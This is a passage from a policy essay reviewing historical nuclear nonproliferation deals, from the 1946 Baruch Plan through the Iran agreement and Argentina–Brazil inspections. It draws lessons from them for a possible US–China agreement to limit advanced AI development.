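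The remaining explanations concern inducement. Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, so American help with atomic energy would have been valuable mainly for the few years before he caught up. By the earlier catch-up calculation, with a 5 percent discount rate, a benefit the Soviets would otherwise lack for 20 years is worth about three and a half times as much as one they would lack for four. Anyone in Washington who believed Groves's longest estimate, 20 years, would have greatly overestimated the offer's value to Stalin.

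The terms also favoured the United States. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Even after handing over its bombs, the United States would have kept the scientists and engineers who knew how to build more, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before learning how. Moscow expected the United States and its allies to dominate whatever organisation ran the system. As Boudreaux and colleagues argued, a rival is unlikely to see such an arrangement as fair.

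Many Americans did not want to give up the monopoly. Groves wrote in his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. Others wanted the bomb to offset the Red Army in Europe, or thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. Baruch's team would support international control only if the United States made no substantial concessions.

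These explanations reinforce one another, but the unequal terms cannot be the full explanation, because Stalin committed himself to building a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and said that he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." This is one diplomat's recollection, but it fits what both governments were doing. If each expected the other to keep working on bombs, neither had much reason to make a generous offer.

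### Could a better offer have succeeded in 1945?

Stimson's direct approach would have avoided Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto, and Stalin might well have signed the agreement. But complying with it would have lengthened the American monopoly. Suppose all three countries had stopped work in October 1945 and the agreement had collapsed two years later. The United States could have taken back its impounded bombs and restarted its factories. The Soviet Union, which in reality needed four years, would still have had nearly all of that work ahead of it and might not have had a bomb until 1951. Stalin would therefore have had good reason to sign and keep working in secret, and without inspectors he could have done so easily.

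A more generous offer would have shared technical knowledge early and put some of the new Authority's plants on Soviet territory, leaving the Soviet Union much less exposed if the deal failed. In Stafford and Trager's terms, Washington would have been offering knowledge rather than a benefit it could withdraw.

Sharing knowledge would have shortened the American monopoly by a few years at most if the Soviets were going to have a bomb in four years anyway, but perhaps by well over a decade if they needed 20. Long estimates of Soviet catch-up time therefore made a generous offer seem to give up far more of the American lead than it would have, and made an attack seem less urgent.

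Even so, such an offer would probably have failed. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and Congress and much of the public believed in an "atomic secret" that the country had to protect. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking alone would not have been enough, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or far less conflict over Europe and Asia. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. But Zaidi and Dafoe have limited evidence about Soviet decisions, and a single case cannot show how a different offer would have fared.

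Talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb existed might have had a slightly better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project and start negotiating. Stalin would have heard about the bomb from his allies as well as from his spies, and neither side would yet have had a weapon to surrender. But Bohr had no detailed plan for inspection, and both leaders came to regard him as a security risk.

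The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated on limiting nuclear weapons. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. By then other states were being asked to give up weapons that the two superpowers would keep.

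## Rewards and security guarantees that ended nuclear weapons programmes

Since 1945, about three times as many states have started and stopped nuclear weapons programmes as have built weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *Deproliferation Dynamics*, which summarises research by the political scientist Rupal Mehta. Some of them stopped in return for protection, reactors, money or relief from sanctions. Their leaders gave up a technology they thought important to national survival, and an ambitious AI agreement would require China to do roughly the same.

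*Security Assurances* (Knopf, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of protection. A positive assurance is a promise to help a state that faces a nuclear attack or threat. A negative assurance is a nuclear power's promise not to attack or threaten a state with nuclear weapons. An ally can offer both, but an adversary can realistically offer only a negative assurance.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

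The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty committed its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament.

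Scholars disagree about whether countries really agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian nuclear assistance. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to civilian nuclear assistance, which they think helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo the weapons, though they acknowledge that alliances mattered too.

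It is doubtful that most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. The United States had been offering such help since Atoms for Peace in 1953, long before the treaty existed. India never signed, but it built reactors with American and Canadian help, and the United States reopened nuclear trade with it in 2008. Many signatories could not have built a bomb or did not want one, and they benefited from their neighbours' restraint even if they were never given a reactor. The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted the treaty for their own reasons, and they submitted identical drafts in 1967 and pressed their allies to join.

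Civilian nuclear technology may have mattered more as something the supplier could take away than as a reward. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Energy programmes attract monitoring that can uncover secret work, and they make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. This eases but does not remove the worry that peaceful assistance spreads weapons, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

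The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for persuading China to stop developing advanced AI, because it let China keep its bombs and required restraint only from states that had not yet tested one. A similar AI treaty would include China among the countries allowed to keep the technology and require all others to do without it.

### Protection on condition of restraint

South Korea started looking into nuclear weapons when the United States seemed to be leaving. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 American troops, one of the two divisions stationed there. President Park Chung-hee kept asking for firmer promises of protection, and that August his government set up two agencies that would oversee a weapons programme, as Lanoszka (2018) recounts in *Atomic Assurance*. Physicists were working on a bomb design by late 1972. Park told his scientists to build bombs by 1977,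 according to a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger published by the National Security Archive (2017).

American officials had detected South Korea's nuclear weapons programme by the end of 1974. The country was still far from a bomb, but it planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Kissinger's aides Lodal and Elliott reported that officials wanted to warn Seoul that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, including a loan for South Korea's second power reactor, Kori 2. In another version of the memo, the aides worried that North Korea would ask its allies for the same capability.

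Washington combined the warning with reassurance. President Ford told Park that the remaining US troops would stay, and his administration rejected Pentagon proposals to restructure them. It also offered South Korea advanced military equipment and proposed a shared plant where several Asian countries could process their fuel.

The threat to civilian nuclear assistance was powerful because South Korea was industrialising quickly and running short of energy. Imports had grown from under 10 percent of its energy to more than 50 percent by the early 1970s. Nuclear power was the obvious remedy, and the United States supplied most of the enriched uranium available outside the communist countries.

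It is less clear whether the United States also threatened to end the alliance. Lanoszka finds no document proving that it did. But the British ambassador in Seoul recorded that his American counterpart, Richard Sneider, had told him of orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw its nuclear weapons. Such a threat could easily have backfired, because fear of abandonment had started the programme. Park told an interviewer in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection, as *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts. American officials saw "an element of bluff" in the South Korean position, according to a memo in the National Security Archive, and kept up the pressure.

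South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. It ended talks with France about the plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Canada and France had helped by cooperating with Washington, as the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* explains.

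The problem returned almost at once. President Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw all American ground forces from South Korea, and South Korean scientists began talking to the American ambassador about needing a stronger nuclear guarantee. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korea was still violating nuclear safeguards in the early 1980s. In 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about South Korea's ability to build nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* notes that the Washington Declaration, a renewed American commitment made that year, has only partly calmed the debate about building them. American protection has kept South Korea from building a bomb for half a century, but the United States has had to keep renewing it.

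Taiwan's programme began after China tested a bomb in 1964. By the mid-1970s Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and was building a small plant to extract it. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop work on extraction and agreed in 1977 to dismantle the plant. Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel, weapons and protection from China. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* uses Taiwan as one of two cases to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

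The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Taiwan then secretly resumed some of its nuclear work, until a senior official in the programme defected to the United States in 1988 and the United States made Taiwan close the reactor. It was able to stop the programme again, despite no longer promising to defend Taiwan, because Taiwan still depended on it for weapons and nuclear fuel.

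### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 4,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Journal on World Affairs' *Relinquishing the Third Largest Nuclear Arsenal in the World* (2020). It had physical custody of the long-range missiles, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine might have gained full control in time, but with its economy collapsing, it would then have had to maintain warheads that Russia had always serviced.

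In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the remaining warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and cancel some of its energy debts, and the United States promised economic aid and at least $175 million to help with dismantling. Nobody threatened to attack Ukraine if it refused, but it would have been isolated and without the Western aid it badly needed, and it depended heavily on Russian energy.

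As the security part of the deal, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in Budapest that December to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult each other if a dispute arose over the promises. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but American negotiators would offer only "assurances", because a guarantee might have implied that the United States had a duty to fight for Ukraine as it would for a NATO ally.

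The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could veto any action by the Council. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, although the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige them to do either.

Keeping the weapons might not have prevented the invasions, since Ukraine might never have been able to use them. Ukraine exchanged warheads for fuel in stages over about two years, and each side could stop if the other did. But the promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold for decades after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold, and one of the countries that made it was Russia, which Ukraine feared most. China would face the same problem if it permanently closed its AI laboratories in return for American promises.

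### Offers from an adversary

Libya gave up the least, because its programme was still years from producing a weapon. It had bought a bomb design and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had assembled few of the centrifuges. Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq. In October Western officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

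The invasion of Iraq must have frightened Gaddafi, but Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, and sanctions had damaged its oil industry for years. He probably responded to both the threat and the reward. Washington delivered the reward fairly promptly, lifting most of its sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006.

In 2011 Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him in October. The 2003 deal had not promised to keep him in power, so Western governments could say they had not broken it. But in March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said the deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. An assurance that covered only China's borders would likewise make no promise about the Communist Party's rule, and the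 party's leaders also worry about losing power at home.

**North Korea.** By 1994 North Korea had a working reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and American intelligence thought it might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. That spring North Korea removed reactor fuel containing enough for several more. The Clinton administration prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing the site, but feared a war that could devastate Seoul. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October.

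North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. It also promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, steps towards normal relations, and a formal assurance that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

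The freeze lasted eight years. During that time, two larger reactors that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year decayed unfinished. But Congress disliked the deal, the oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. When American officials confronted it that October, the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

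Both sides had reason to delay, since North Korea would lose its bargaining power by dismantling its plants and Washington would lose its own by finishing the reactors. The agreement still gained considerable time. A pacing agreement that froze the largest AI projects for eight years would be a remarkable success by the standards of AI, even if it then collapsed.

**Iran.** Before its 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it had about 19,000 centrifuges and, by American estimates, could have made enough uranium for a bomb in two or three months. The agreement limited it to about 6,100 installed centrifuges for ten years and a small stock of low-enriched uranium for 15 years, and let in more inspectors. Under these limits, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough uranium for a bomb. In return, it got relief from sanctions and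 access to tens of billions of dollars of its own money. The sanctions, and repeated warnings from the United States and Israel that they might use force, put pressure on Iran to accept the offer.

International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. But President Trump withdrew in May 2018, about 28 months after the agreement took effect, and brought back the sanctions. He had complained that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. A review in an ISSF roundtable on American nonproliferation policy cites the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party.

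Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, two days before a planned round of American–Iranian talks, and the United States then bombed three of them. Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

Iran's experience tests Justen's idea of keeping a halted programme in reserve. Iran had stored most of its spare centrifuges instead of destroying them, so it could rebuild its programme when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement. Rebuilding did not bring the United States back into the agreement, and the rebuilt programme became a reason to attack Iran. China could punish an attack far more severely than Iran could, so a reserve should be safer for China, but American leaders might still see it as a threat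 if China restarted its laboratories.

The United States could have made its side of these deals more reliable. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, for example by explaining clearly which business is legal and guaranteeing exports. He also suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, instead of withholding relief until the other state changes its behaviour in many areas. But damage to the US reputation is harder to repair. According to Ifri (2024), the cases of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine have made the United States seem a less trustworthy partner in such bargains.

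### South Africa's own decision

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear arsenal and then gave it up. It had six bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered the country's scientists to take them apart. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk told the world about the bombs only in 1993.

No foreign government offered anything in return for this decision, because none had officially been told that the bombs existed. The threat that had led South Africa's leaders to build them was disappearing. Cuba had agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, Namibia was about to become independent and the Soviet Union was in decline. De Klerk was also starting to dismantle apartheid and wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government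 led by the African National Congress.

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, warns against explaining nuclear programmes by national security alone, because they also serve domestic interests. The end of South Africa's programme fits this warning well. A reward helps most when a government already has its own reasons to stop, and outsiders can easily give the reward too much credit. In China, fear of losing control of AI might be such a reason.

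### What comparisons across many countries found

Cross-country studies generally support the idea that protection reduces interest in nuclear weapons, but they differ on which kind of protection does. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

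Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, found strong evidence that stationing nuclear weapons in a country reduces its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that stationing troops there does. This conflicts with Lanoszka's account of South Korea, where the departure of American troops set off the nuclear programme even though the number of American nuclear weapons did not change. Reiter's evidence covers more countries. But protectors tend to send troops to the most endangered places, which are also the most tempted to build a bomb, so comparing countries may understate how much troops help. According to Lanoszka, more than half of the 30 or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States.

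Sanctions seem to work better before a programme begins. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, examined countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, along with a new list of American sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting a programme, but have failed to stop programmes already under way. Only insulated, inward-looking governments have gone ahead despite the threat, so the United States ends up imposing sanctions on the countries least likely to yield. If AI follows a similar pattern, chip controls would be better at discouraging new competitors than at stopping China, which has been building advanced AI for years and has already adapted to the controls.

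Mehta studied every state that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity, and argues in *Delaying Doomsday* that states are most likely to stop when negotiators offer rewards and threaten punishment if the programme continues, with military force as a possibility in the background. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly praises the book's evidence but objects that the analysis records only whether sanctions existed, so it treats a travel ban on a few officials the same as cutting off an entire industry. The review also objects that the analysis leaves open whether threats of force are part of the reason states want nuclear weapons.

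*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) addresses that second objection by examining whether each policy made a weapons-seeking state shrink or expand its programme. The study covers 1945 to 2012 and compares ten policies. It counts a programme as shrinking if the state made any reduction in its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, even if the programme continued.

| Policy in a given year | Programme shrank the next year: with the policy / without it | Programme expanded the next year: with the policy / without it |
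|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 12% / 5% | 15% / 14% |
| Limited defence agreement | 14% / 6% | 14% / 15% |
| Foreign aid | 6% / 9% | 13% / 16% |
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 6% / 9% | 16% / 14% |
| Explicit military threat | 8% / 8% | 23% / 14% |
| Military dispute | 9% / 6% | 16% / 10% |

After Petrovics adjusted for other policies and the period, cooperation agreements still multiplied by about 1.8 the odds that a programme would shrink. Military disputes multiplied the odds of shrinking by about 2.8, but they also multiplied the odds of expanding by about 1.9, so force could backfire. The effects of sanctions, aid, limited defence agreements and explicit threats could all have been due to chance. Only 26 observations involved an explicit threat, and the programme expanded after six of them.

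Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than a one-off payment because it also signals friendly intentions. This is plausible and agrees with Stafford and Trager's argument about why cash fails. But the measure has a serious weakness. The five recognised nuclear powers account for 58 of the 103 years in which a state cut back in the study's full list of cases, and the United States alone accounts for 19. If the main results include those years, some apparent successes may be nuclear powers closing old plants they no longer needed. Friendly states may also be more willing both to sign cooperation agreements and to cut back, in which case the agreements did not cause the cuts.

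Mehta and Petrovics disagree about threats partly because they measure different things. A threat could help persuade a government to sign a deal that ends its programme, as it may have in Libya, and still lead other governments to build more plants in the meantime.

### Offering protection to a nuclear-armed rival

Most of the states that made these bargains were much weaker than the United States. Only South Africa had a finished arsenal fully under its own control, and it did not disarm in response to an offer. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons and an AI industry only months behind the American one, and its fears differ from those of the states that disarmed.

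| State | Weapons when it decided | Main danger it feared | Who made the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | None | North Korea | The United States, its ally |
| Taiwan | None | China | The United States, its ally until 1980 |
| Ukraine | Thousands, without full control | Russia | The United States, Britain and Russia |
| Libya | None | The United States | The United States and Britain |
| North Korea | Perhaps material for one or two | The United States | The United States |
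| Iran | None | The United States and Israel | The United States and five other powers |
| South Africa | Six | Soviet-backed forces in the region | Nobody |

South Korea and Taiwan, which received offers from their protector, still have no nuclear weapons. Libya, North Korea and Iran made deals with the country they feared. Libya's government was later overthrown, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and Iran ended up at war. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising, with other countries, to respect its borders. Offers from a protector worked better in these cases, but the cases are few and famous, and a deal that quietly held would attract less attention.

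Suppose a state without a bomb faces a 20 percent chance of invasion by its neighbour, and that having its own bomb would cut the risk to 5 percent. If an ally's troops would also cut it to 5 percent, the state does not need the bomb. Now suppose China thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States would exploit China if it gave up its advanced AI, and a 5 percent chance if it kept it. American troops and missiles cannot reduce this danger because they are part of it. Washington can offer only a promise to hold back. To consider itself as safe as before, China would have to think the promise had at least a 75 percent chance of restraining the United States in cases where it would otherwise exploit China.

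The United States could promise to defend allies such as South Korea or Japan from Chinese cyberattacks designed with advanced AI if they agreed not to build dangerous AI systems of their own. That would reduce the number of countries that had to join a pacing agreement, but it would not help persuade China to join, and China might see the promise as another alliance against it.

Washington also had leverage over South Korea and Taiwan because they depended on American fuel and equipment. In research summarised in the Belfer Center's *Why do States Abandon Nuclear Weapons?*, Gerzhoy argues that a state's response to foreign pressure depends on how much its security requires the weapon and how much it needs resources that the other side controls. Both factors weaken American leverage over China, which sees AI as vital and is deliberately reducing its need for American chips.

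Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation* explains that a state can get a rival to stop building nuclear weapons without making concessions if the rival fears a preventive attack or finds the weapons too expensive. If the rival can credibly threaten to build them, the state has to offer concessions. China's nuclear weapons make an American attack less believable, and China is already paying for its AI programme, so the United States has to offer it concessions.

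The peaceful and dangerous uses of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. A power reactor can run on fuel that is unsuitable for bombs, and inspectors can count the fuel. A general AI model may help design both medicines and weapons, and copying it requires no factory. Keeping the model on American computers would reduce the danger, but China would then depend on a rival, whereas South Korea depended on an ally for its reactor fuel.

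Argentina and Brazil are a more encouraging precedent for rivals of similar strength. Both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. As elected governments replaced military ones, their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. Neither could protect the other or wanted to depend on it, but the arrangement didn't require this, because each gave up the same thing and could see what the other was doing. The agency still operates, and neither country has built a nuclear weapon. However, neither had built one by then either, and their rivalry was much milder than the one between the United States and China.
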